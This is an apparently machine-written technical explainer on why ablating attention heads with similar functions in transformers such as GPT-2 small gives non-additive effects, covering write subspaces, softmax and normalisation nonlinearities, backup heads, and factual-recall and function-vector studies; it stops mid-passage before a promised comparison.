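# Why attention heads with the same function do not add up: separate subspaces as separate controls

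## How attention heads write to a shared vector, and how their effects are measured

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a network produce which behaviour, often find several heads in one model that appear to do the same job. Removing or strengthening those heads together rarely has the effect that the results for single heads would predict. One explanation is that each head writes in its own few directions of a vector that the whole network shares, so the heads act as separate controls on later layers rather than as copies of one part.

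### The residual stream

The shared vector is the residual stream. There is one for every token position, and in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model behind much of this research, it has 768 numbers. It starts as the token's embedding: a learned vector for the token plus a learned vector for its position. Twelve layers follow, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms one position at a time with no input from the others. Heads and MLPs "read" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "write" by adding their result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made the resulting sum their starting point for taking transformers apart. At position i the stream is

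x(i) = e(i) + Δ₁(i) + Δ₂(i) + … + Δₙ(i)

where e(i) is the embedding and each Δ is the output of one earlier component. The equality is exact. By the end of GPT-2 small the sum contains the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, plus some constant bias terms. A write stays in the vector unless a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that do so.

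After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities. Before every read, including the unembedding's, the model applies layer normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so a large write by one component slightly changes the effect of every other write.

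### What one head can read and write

A head does two separable things. Its QK circuit, made of a query matrix and a key matrix, sets how much attention each position pays to each earlier one. Its OV circuit, made of a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, sets what the head takes from those positions and what it adds to the stream. If A(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, the head's output is

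h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j)

so the head takes a weighted average over position i and those before it, and passes it through one fixed matrix, the product W_O W_V, or OV matrix.

That matrix is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 in GPT-2 small because W_V compresses the stream from 768 numbers to 64. If two stream vectors differ only in directions that W_V sends to zero, the head copies the same thing from both. W_O then expands the 64 numbers back to 768 by using them as weights on its 64 columns. Every output of the head is therefore a mixture of those 64 columns, which span the head's write subspace. The directions W_V responds to form a read subspace, and the query and key matrices have their own read subspaces, also with at most 64 dimensions each.

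Each head writes to a subspace of 64 dimensions, a twelfth of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can therefore easily write to disjoint subspaces and not interact. But all 144 heads can't do so, because they would need 9,216 dimensions, twelve times what the stream has. Whether two particular heads have separate subspaces has to be measured. The part of a write subspace that matters on a given task can also be much smaller than 64 dimensions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found heads whose signals take up one or two.

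An earlier write influences a later head only as far as it falls inside one of the later head's read subspaces, and there are three ways in:

- Through the queries, the write changes what the later head looks for from its current position.
- Through the keys, it changes which earlier positions match.
- Through the values, it changes what the later head copies once it attends.

Changing the queries or keys alters where attention goes, while changing the values alters only the content it moves. This distinction affects whether the heads' effects add. Elhage and colleagues observe that in a one-layer model without MLPs, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens once the recorded attention patterns are frozen (they set layer normalisation aside). Attention itself is not linear. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses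 the fact that the score between two positions is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at the other. Softmax then normalises the scores, so raising one position's score lowers the attention to the others.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only the weights of seven models to score every pair of an earlier and a later component by how well the directions the earlier one writes align with those the later one reads. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs scored far from what random orientation would give, some much more aligned and others much less, so trained heads are not oriented at random in the residual stream. But the scores show which channels the weights permit, not whether any text uses them. They also compare what one component writes with what another reads, so they don't show whether two heads with the same function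 write to the same subspace.

### The indirect object task

The indirect object task is a standard exercise for studying how heads work together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to trace a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. The prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The task can be solved by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Four kinds of head carry out most of this procedure.

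- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and write a signal about where the earlier one stands.
- Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first one ("went"), and supply much the same signal.
- Inhibition heads, at the last token, attend to the second "John" and write a signal that turns later attention away from that name.
- Name-mover heads, also at the last token, attend to the remaining name and write in the direction that raises its logit.

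All three ways of reading an earlier write occur along this chain. An induction head attends to "went" through its keys, because a head in an earlier layer has copied "John" into the stream at the position after it, where "went" sits. Inhibition heads read the duplicate signal through their values, and name-movers read the inhibition signal through their queries. The evidence is firmer for some heads than for others. Wang and colleagues used several tests to check that name-movers copy names, but say that they left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

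### Three meanings of "the same function"

A claim that two heads implement the same function may mean that they have similar attention patterns, write similar outputs, or have similar effects on behaviour. The circuit for this task contains heads that are similar in one of these respects but differ in another.

GPT-2 small has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head, counting from zero), that attend to names just as the name-movers do but write in the opposite direction, lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name-movers. Sorting heads by attention pattern alone would group them with the name-movers, even though their effects are opposite.

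Duplicate-token and induction heads, by contrast, attend to different tokens but both give the inhibition heads information about the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of both kinds of head with outputs from sentences in which that position signal was altered, the drop in performance was at least 88% as large as when they did the same to the inhibition heads themselves. The two kinds of head therefore share a role, but the experiment did not test whether they write this information in the same directions.

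Heads that behave similarly on inspection can also have different effects. The model contains backup heads, some of which attend and copy much as name-movers do but contribute little until the name-movers are removed.

Two heads have similar outputs in a loose sense if, for example, both raise the score of "Mary" when the unembedding converts what they write into token scores. In a strict sense, their outputs are similar if they write along the same directions of the stream, and so to the same subspace. The explanation by separate subspaces requires heads that are similar only in the loose sense.

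### Measuring what a head does

Researchers measure what a head contributes by replacing its output and observing how the model's answer changes. The usual interventions differ in what they replace the output with. The examples use head 9.9, one of the three name-movers, on the sentence about Mary and John.

| Intervention | New value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Replace the 768 numbers that 9.9 writes at the last token with zeros |
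| Mean ablation | The head's average over a reference set of prompts | Average 9.9's output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, and insert that |
| Resample ablation | The head's value on another prompt | Insert 9.9's output from "Anna and Peter went to the store; Tom gave a drink to" |
| Activation patching | Any internal value from another run | Run "Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to", insert 9.9's output from the original sentence, and see whether the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary" |

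*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes ablation, which removes a head's output, from patching, which replaces it, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat every ablation as a kind of patching. They recommend using values from a real, slightly different prompt rather than zero, which has no special meaning inside the network. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant, which may be why Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. For example, if head 9.9 also writes "a name comes next" on every prompt of this form, mean ablation leaves that part untouched.

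Results also depend on the direction in which a value is transferred between runs. Putting a value from a changed prompt into the original run tests whether the original value was necessary, and the opposite transfer tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that can each produce the answer alone. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, while restoring one brings the answer back. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on a vision model, lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference prompts as choices that affect results but that researchers often fail to state.

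The most common metric is the logit difference, the score of the right token minus the score of its main competitor (here, "Mary" minus "John"). GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the metric because anything that promotes both names equally cancels out. Accuracy depends more on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues found "Mary" ahead of "John" on 99.3% of examples, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task. A rule requiring "Mary" to beat every other token, not just "John", would produce such a gap.

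The logit difference also suits questions about addition because, apart from the final normalisation, it is a linear function of the stream. A write that adds 1 to it does so whatever the starting point. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. However, the logit difference measures only one direction of the final stream. Two heads can contribute equally along that direction while their writes differ in the other 767 dimensions, so equal scores are not evidence that the heads share a subspace.

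What the metric registers also depends on how much of the network may respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out the definitions. The total effect of replacing a head's output is the change in the answer when everything downstream recomputes. For 9.9, that means inserting the new value and letting the rest of the model run. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output, so that only the head's own term in the sum differs. For a change from h to h′ at the last token it comes to

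direct effect = (h′ − h) · (u_Mary − u_John) / σ

where the u's are the unembedding vectors of the two names, with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in, and σ is the scaling factor, held at its original value. A duplicate-token head has no direct effect at all on this task: it writes at the second "John", and other heads have to carry its signal to the last token. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments "direct" is somewhat broader, since they hold the other heads fixed but let the MLPs respond.

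By that formula, the direct effects of several heads add up exactly. Ablation measures total effects, which do not add up this way. Replacing the direct contribution of any one of the three name-movers causes a large drop in the logit difference, yet the difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads at once. A similar result holds in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model from Anthropic. To stop it from repeating a name it had seen earlier in the prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the keys of roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads compensate when their patterns are not frozen.

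## Where a sum of vectors stops being a sum of effects

To measure how far total effects depart from a simple sum, let y be an output measure such as the logit difference, and let M be a set of heads. The effect of ablating M is

effect(M) = y(intact model) − y(model without M)

and the interaction of two heads is the part of their joint effect that the single effects leave over:

I(1,2) = effect(1,2) − effect(1) − effect(2)

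If I(1,2) is zero, the heads are additive. A positive value means that ablating both heads reduces performance more than the single ablations predict, as happens when either head suffices without the other. A negative value means that ablating both reduces performance less than predicted, as happens when one head depends on the other's output, because ablating either one already disrupts the computation.

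The formula also works for groups of heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, ablating heads by replacing their outputs with those from prompts in which no name repeats. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction is about −2.5. The 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, but once it is ablated they push towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1. Wang found an interaction of the same sign among induction heads in four models. The effects of ablating the five strongest heads and the rest of their group separately add up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group.

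### Interactions among three or more heads

With three heads, the pair interactions may still leave something over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the interaction of a set T of any size with the Möbius formula, a standard tool of combinatorics:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) · effect(A), summed over all subsets A of T

where |T| is the number of heads in T, and the effect of the empty set is zero. For three heads this comes to

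I(1,2,3) = effect(1,2,3) − effect(1,2) − effect(1,3) − effect(2,3) + effect(1) + effect(2) + effect(3)

For a single head, I(1) equals effect(1). Summing I(T) over every non-empty subset T of M gives exactly effect(M) for any network, because each I(T) is what remains of effect(T) after subtracting the terms for T's smaller subsets. Gong and colleagues apply the formula to the whole vector of logits, but it also works for a single number such as the logit difference. The formula identifies the non-additive part of an effect but doesn't explain what causes it.

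There is one term for each non-empty subset of heads, so a circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million terms. Gong and colleagues avoid computing them all by measuring each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set S of heads. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of all interactions that contain that head and at least one member of S. This takes only two scans over the candidate heads, but it doesn't separate pairwise terms from higher-order ones, and terms of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

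Measuring interactions only between pairs can miss a joint effect entirely. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, analyse a system with three binary inputs whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One can only guess the output until all three inputs are known. So if one starts with every input hidden and reveals them, all single effects and pair interactions are zero, and the entire gain in prediction comes from the third-order term. If one starts with every input visible instead, the single effects are not zero, because hiding any one input reduces the prediction to a guess.

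### A linear reader adds writes at any angle

Suppose that some later computation reads a score w · x from the stream, where w is a fixed vector. The unembedding is such a reader if the normalisation factor is fixed, and so is a later head's OV circuit if its attention pattern is fixed. If two heads write h₁ and h₂ into a stream that otherwise holds r, then

w · (r + h₁ + h₂) = w · r + w · h₁ + w · h₂

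Setting the first write to zero removes w · h₁ from the output, setting the second to zero removes w · h₂, and setting both to zero removes the sum. The angle between h₁ and h₂ does not appear in the formula, so the interaction is zero whether the heads write along the same direction or at right angles.

Separate subspaces therefore cannot by themselves stop effects from adding. Effects fail to add only if the component that reads the vectors is nonlinear or something else changes in response to the ablation. For example, the second head may write a different vector once the first is removed.

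Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it is a matter of curvature. The same algebra works for two writes into one stream. If F stands for the whole downstream computation, and F is smooth, then

F(r + h₁ + h₂) − F(r + h₁) − F(r + h₂) + F(r) = h₁ᵀ H h₂

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, averaged over the parallelogram that the two writes span. A linear F has no second derivatives, so the right side vanishes. For a curved F, H determines which pairs of directions interact. Take two perpendicular coordinates x₁ and x₂, with one head writing along each. If F multiplies them, the heads interact although their writes are orthogonal. If F is x₁² + x₂², they don't, whereas two heads that both write along x₁ do. Separate subspaces can thus prevent an interaction, provided that the later computation keeps them separate.

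Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns hand-written programs into transformer weights. Tracr gives each program variable its own orthogonal subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, every interaction was below 0.00001. The other 30 had some non-zero interactions despite the orthogonal subspaces. These can arise only where an operation combines two changing quantities, for instance by comparing two counts. Trained models may not store variables in orthogonal subspaces at all.

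### Softmax in a later head

The best-known nonlinear reader is the softmax inside a later attention head. Suppose such a head divides its attention between two tokens, A and B. If A's score exceeds B's by d, the attention on A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose also that the scores start equal and that two earlier heads each add 2 to A's score. Attention on A is then 0.500 with neither head, 0.881 with one, and 0.982 with both. These numbers, and those derived from them below, are calculated from the softmax formula, not measured in a model.

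Adding either head alone raises the attention by 0.381, but adding both raises it by 0.482, less than the sum of 0.762, so the heads look partly redundant. Ablating either head from the full pair lowers the attention by 0.101, but ablating both lowers it by 0.482, or 2.4 times the sum, so the same heads look more than additive. These results are consistent because the sign of the interaction depends on the starting state. Counting gains from the state with neither head gives an interaction of 0.482 − 0.762 = −0.280, and counting losses from the state with both gives 0.482 − 0.202 = +0.280. The two figures are equal and opposite for any two heads, since both compare the same four values of the output.

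Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed score is not enough to distinguish redundancy from synergy. They instead record how much a component adds when combined with different sets of other components. Its smallest gain is its uniqueness, its gain alone minus its smallest gain is its redundancy, and its largest gain minus its gain alone is its synergy. They measure prediction loss rather than attention, but applied to this example, their definitions give each head a uniqueness of 0.101, a redundancy of 0.280 and no synergy.

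The sign also depends on the initial scores. In the following table, the two heads write the same vectors in every row, and only A's initial lead over B differs.

| Initial lead of A | Attention with 0, 1 and 2 heads | Sum of single gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.482 |
| −2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| −4 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.500 | 0.202 | 0.482 |

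The heads' combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects in the first row, equal to it in the second and larger in the third. This happens because the slope of the softmax changes with attention. At attention s the slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 0.5 and about 0.02 when s is 0.982. Adding a head when attention is already near its limit therefore has little effect.

Nothing in the example fixes the directions of the two writes. The heads could write along one direction of the later head's query subspace, or along two directions that both match A's key. Both cases give scores of 2 and 4, so the shortfall is no evidence about whether the heads share a subspace. (With more than two tokens to choose from, the directions can matter in further ways.)

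Softmax can also hide the effect of a change in the later head's own scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a head that splits its attention equally between two positions holding the same value, while a third position holds a different one. Suppressing the score of either of the matching positions moves its weight to the other, so the output changes only when both are suppressed. In Llama-3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of ablating each alone. The direction of this gap is unsurprising, because Edin and colleagues had selected cases in which the attended positions contributed nearly the same thing. The frequency of such cases is more informative. Every input contained some, with an average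 of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

A second nonlinearity comes before the softmax, because an attention score is the product of a query and a key. If one head changes the query and another changes the key, the score includes a term that is present only when both changes are made. Edin and colleagues illustrate the double counting with a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting either factor to zero lowers the product by 180, and so does setting both to zero. Adding the two separate losses therefore gives 360, twice the actual loss.

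### Normalisation and the angle between two writes

Writes also interact because they all share one normalisation factor. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, show that if the stream is a sum of parts a, b and c, a reader that extracts only a receives a/|a + b + c| instead, where the bars denote length. They prove that parts in separate subspaces stay independent only if the subspaces are orthogonal and every part keeps a constant length. Zero ablation breaks the second condition because it reduces a write's length to zero, whereas swapping in an orthogonal write of the same length would not break it.

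The angle between two writes now makes a difference. Two writes of length 1 in the same direction add up to a vector of length 2, whereas at right angles they add up to one of length √2, or about 1.41. Suppose first that the stream contains nothing else:

- In the same direction, normalisation rescales the pair from 2 to 1, which is also the length of one write after normalisation. The second head adds nothing.
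- At right angles, a reader tuned to the first head's direction receives 1 when that head writes alone and 0.71 when both write. The second head weakens the first, although the reader does not respond to the second head's direction at all.

In a real stream, the two writes are a small part of the total. Suppose the rest has length 10 and is perpendicular to both. Two writes in the same direction then produce a reading only 1.5% below twice the single reading, while a second write at right angles to the first lowers the first head's reading by 0.5%. These figures again come from a constructed example. In practice, the effect of normalisation depends on how large the writes are relative to everything else. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed in GPT-2 small, removing the name-movers still increased the backup heads' effect by about 80% as much as it did when the factors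 could change.

Without normalisation, a linear reader tuned to one direction receives 2 from two unit writes along that direction, but only 1 if the second write is perpendicular to it. The effects add in both cases (1 + 1 and 1 + 0), so the second write's direction changes the size of its effect without creating an interaction. With a nonlinear reader such as softmax, the effects may not add. If two earlier heads write along perpendicular directions, and each direction controls a different later head with its own softmax, each write raises attention by 0.381 in its later head and doesn't affect the other's gain. The separate subspaces act as separate controls here only because separate readers use them. If both writes instead lie along one direction read through one softmax, together they raise attention by only 0.482.

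Menary and colleagues looked for conditions that would let one subspace disturb another through normalisation, using small transformers trained to add numbers. They did not observe such a disturbance directly. Weighted by attention, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median, so the constant-length condition held only roughly. They then simulated interference by adding random noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and values. Noise of 1% in every layer lowered accuracy by 10% or more, mostly through heads with spread-out attention. Small noise barely affected heads that attended almost entirely to one token, but at 11% noise, 1% of these sharp patterns jumped to a different token. In principle, two disturbances that are each too small to cause such a jump could cause one together.

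### MLPs and components that respond

Each neuron in an MLP applies a curved function to a weighted sum of the stream. In GPT-2, that function outputs almost zero for strongly negative inputs and almost the input itself for strongly positive ones. An idealised version of this neuron would output its input when positive and zero otherwise. If its input is −3 and each of two heads adds 2, either head alone leaves the output at zero, but both together raise it to 1. If the input starts at 3, each head alone raises the output by 2, and both together raise it by 4. As with the softmax, the output depends only on the weighted sum, so the heads' effects can fail to add up whether they write in the same direction or in different ones.

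Heads can also interact without any nonlinear function, if one head relays what another wrote. Suppose head 1 affects the output only by writing a signal that head 2 passes on, and this signal raises the logit difference by 1. Ablating either head lowers the logit difference by 1, and so does ablating both, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Every step is linear, but removing head 1 changes what head 2 writes, so adding the two separate effects counts the same path twice.

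The indirect object circuit contains relays of this kind. Its inhibition heads pass on information from duplicate-token heads, induction heads and previous-token heads (which copy each token to the position after it). Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each inhibition head and each of these earlier heads, 36 pairs in all. Every interaction was negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503.

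The interaction changes sign if the relay ends in a head that hurts the answer. Ablating negative name-mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 after inhibition head 8.6, which helps direct 10.7's attention, has been ablated. The interaction is therefore positive, at about 0.63. Neither head is a backup for the other, so a positive interaction is not enough to identify a backup.

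For an actual backup, Gong and colleagues construct a minimal model. Let q be 1 when a primary component is present and 0 when it is absent, let b be the same for its backup, and let the output be

q + (1 − q) · b

The output is 1 if at least one of the two components is present and 0 if neither is. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the whole effect comes from the interaction between them. In the intact model, the backup component has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing useful, so no measurement of it there can reveal its role. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are less extreme, since they contribute a little even when the name-mover heads are present.

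### The choice of output measure

An interaction can also come from the scale on which researchers measure the output. Suppose two heads write directly to the logits, each raises "Mary" over "John" by 2, and the names start with equal logits. The logit difference rises by 2 with either head and by 4 with both, so the heads are exactly additive. If "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates, the probability of "Mary" rises from 0.500 to 0.881 with one head and 0.982 with both, the same values as in the attention example. Measured in probability, their interaction is 0.280 in absolute size, even though nothing inside the model causes it. Measured in accuracy, the interaction is even larger when "John" starts ahead by 3, because neither head alone changes the top-scoring name but both together do.

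Heimersheim and Nanda judge that most patching effects are linear and additive in logits, but the interactions measured in GPT-2 small include large exceptions. The choice of scale also changes which parts of a model look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a ratio for how strongly patching effects concentrated on the last token of a sentence's subject during factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For the same patches, the ratio was 4.33 when effects were measured in probability but 1.22 when they were measured in logit difference.

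Some researchers use KL divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved. Gong and colleagues derive how it behaves for a small change v in the logits:

KL ≈ ½ vᵀ F v

where F is a matrix that depends only on the intact model's probabilities. Because v appears twice, doubling the change quadruples the KL. Two heads that shift the logits equally in the same direction therefore produce twice the sum of their single KLs, even though their effects on the logits add exactly. If the shifts are perpendicular in the geometry that F defines, the KLs add.

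*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses KL to measure the effects of heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For a group of ten heads, the joint KL was 0.963 times the sum of the heads' individual KLs in one form of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum in others. The paper attributes the higher ratios to dependencies between the heads. But heads that shift the logits in similar directions could produce ratios above 1 without such dependencies, and only the same comparison in logits would distinguish the two explanations.

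## Factual recall: heads whose contributions do add

When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy", several groups of heads write to the residual stream at the last token, and the unembedding maps what they write linearly to logits. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argued that models recall facts by summing such contributions, most of which would not give the answer alone. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model, on 106 hand-written prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of". They kept only prompts where the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits, and it usually had the highest.

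### Four contributions to one answer

Each prompt names a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (being in a country). Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the stream at its last token. Four mechanisms then act at the end of the prompt:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", largely regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball".
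- Relation heads attend to the relation and raise many answers of the right type, here countries, without favouring the correct one.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLPs at the last token also raise many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

"Italy" is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country, so all four mechanisms raise it. The model's final ranking includes answers from both sets, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Chughtai and colleagues compare the process to a test for divisibility by 6 that gives a number one point for being divisible by 2 and one for being divisible by 3, then answers yes if the total is above 1.5.

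Under the paper's definition, components are "additive" if each contributes directly to the right answer's logit, they favour different sets of answers, and their sum favours the right answer even if a single component does not. This differs from the claim that a joint effect equals the sum of the single effects. Two identical heads would fail the definition even if their effects added exactly, and heads that meet it could still interact under ablation.

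### Splitting a head's effect by source token

To tell the mechanisms apart, Chughtai and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which gives a component's direct effect on the logit of a single answer. Since a head's output is a weighted sum over positions, they could calculate each position's share separately. The part of answer a's logit that a head at position i takes from position j is

attribution(a, j) = A(i, j) · (W_O W_V x(j)) · u_a / σ

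where u_a is the answer's unembedding vector and σ is the frozen scaling factor. A head counts as a subject head for a relation if its average attribution from the subject tokens is more than ten times that from the relation tokens, and as a relation head if the reverse holds. The rest are mixed heads. Chughtai and colleagues call this boundary somewhat arbitrary. Of the ten heads with the largest attributions on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed.

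On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 22.15, a mixed head, combines contributions from the relation tokens and the subject tokens. The contribution from the relation tokens favors "games" (1.08) over "basketball" (1.03). The subject tokens add 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", so "basketball" leads by 1.43 to 1.35 over all tokens.

The split shows where a head read its information, which may not be where the information came from. Earlier heads can move facts about the subject to the relation tokens. On the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranked first among all tokens in the part of head 21.23's output that came from the relation tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention to the subject from every relation token except the last, "Italy" fell to 78th place.

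### What the attributions and ablations test

Attributions are direct effects, so they add up by construction, and this is not evidence that total effects add up. Attributions would add up exactly even if every relation head had a backup head that would replace its contribution if it were removed.

Chughtai and colleagues also ablated each mechanism, cutting only its direct path to the logits because McGrath and colleagues had already observed self-repair in factual recall. The table gives each mechanism's share of the right answer's logit over the whole dataset and the increase in loss from ablation for two of the relations. The shares leave out several components that lower that logit.

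| Mechanism | Share of logit | Loss increase, "is in the country of" | Loss increase, "plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | 250% | 17% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 710% | 254% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 375% | 346% |
| MLPs | 30% | 207% | 483% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For the country prompts, it starts at 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%. Cutting the relation heads' direct path lowers the probability to about 1.6%.

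These ablations show that most of the contributions are large enough to matter. But they remove the same direct term that the attributions measure, one mechanism at a time. The paper reports no ablation of several mechanisms together, such as the subject heads and the relation heads, while the rest of the model recomputes, so it leaves open whether total effects add.

Chughtai and colleagues let the rest of the model respond in one experiment, where they swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts with the same relation but different subjects. If those heads carried information about the subject, the swap should have reduced performance. On average, performance did not fall for sports, while the logit difference fell slightly for countries. This supports the view that relation heads in Pythia-2.8b work mostly independently of the subject, but the experiment tests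 only one possible dependence.

Other dependences could make the components' total effects interact. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the MLPs at the last token may build on what the relation heads write. If so, ablating the heads and the MLPs separately would count the part of the heads' effect that passes through the MLPs twice. Subject head 17.2 also attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city, so its contribution depends on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries.

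The dependence between heads is clearer in the larger Pythia-6.9b. Its head 26.6 attends only to the relation tokens, yet it raises the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head raised the logits of the same sports for every player, so an earlier head must have moved facts about the player to the relation tokens. They concluded that their set of mechanisms may not hold at every scale, and that larger models probably use more sophisticated circuits.

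The choice of metric also affects which contributions are visible. Relation heads raise the logits of "Italy" and "Albania" by similar amounts, so their contributions would almost cancel out in the logit difference between the two. Chughtai and colleagues instead measured the right answer's logit relative to the average over the vocabulary. They make the same point about the indirect object task, where the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" isolates how the model picks the right name but leaves out how it comes to predict a name at all.

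None of this shows whether the heads write to separate subspaces. Subject heads and relation heads both write partly along the direction that raises "Italy", but a linear reader adds their writes at any angle. Chughtai and colleagues did not compare the write subspaces. They had originally been looking for something else, attention head superposition, in which several heads that seem to do the same job are really one unit spread over all of them. In their constructed example, two heads handle three answers:

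- Head X writes A + 2B − 2C, and is active when the right answer is A or B.
- Head Y writes A − 2B + 2C, and is active when the right answer is A or C.

When the answer is A, both heads are active, the B and C terms cancel, and the sum is 2A. The heads' outputs add exactly, but either head alone would favour a wrong answer. Chughtai and colleagues did not find that factual recall worked this way.

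### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, added up the outputs of several heads and tested whether the sum could make a model perform a task. Their prompts contain ten examples of the task, such as words paired with their antonyms, followed by a new word for the model to answer. For each head, they averaged the output at the last token over 100 such prompts. They inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they selected the ten heads with the largest effects across 18 tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task.

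Adding this vector about a third of the way through GPT-J, on prompts with no examples, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, with a sum over 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, though including the others made little difference in GPT-J.

The ten averages come from different layers, and averaging removes whatever the heads' outputs had in common on a particular prompt, but their sum still works when added to the residual stream at a single layer. So the outputs can be combined into one vector without losing most of their effect, and the heads don't need to respond to one another on each prompt.

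Todd and colleagues did not test whether the heads' combined effect equals the sum of their individual effects. For most tasks in GPT-J, accuracy began to level off at around ten heads. The heads may overlap in what they do, but accuracy could also level off if their effects added. Todd and colleagues ranked the heads by strength, so each new head was weaker than the last, and accuracy cannot rise above 100%.

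There is evidence that the later computation is nonlinear. A function vector has almost no effect when it is added to the residual stream in the last layers, so it doesn't simply raise the right answers' logits through the unembedding. Antonyms also can't be produced by adding a fixed vector to a word's embedding. If adding the vector to "big" gave "small", adding it to "small" would have to give "big", which is possible only if the vector is zero. Later layers therefore have to combine the function vector with the word in the prompt, and when the output depends on such a combination, the effects of the ten writes need not add.

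Todd and colleagues also added function vectors for different tasks. To make GPT-J give the capital of the last country in a list, they added the vectors for "capital of the first country" and "copy the last item", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The results below compare this sum with a vector taken directly from examples of the combined task, and with a prompt containing ten examples.

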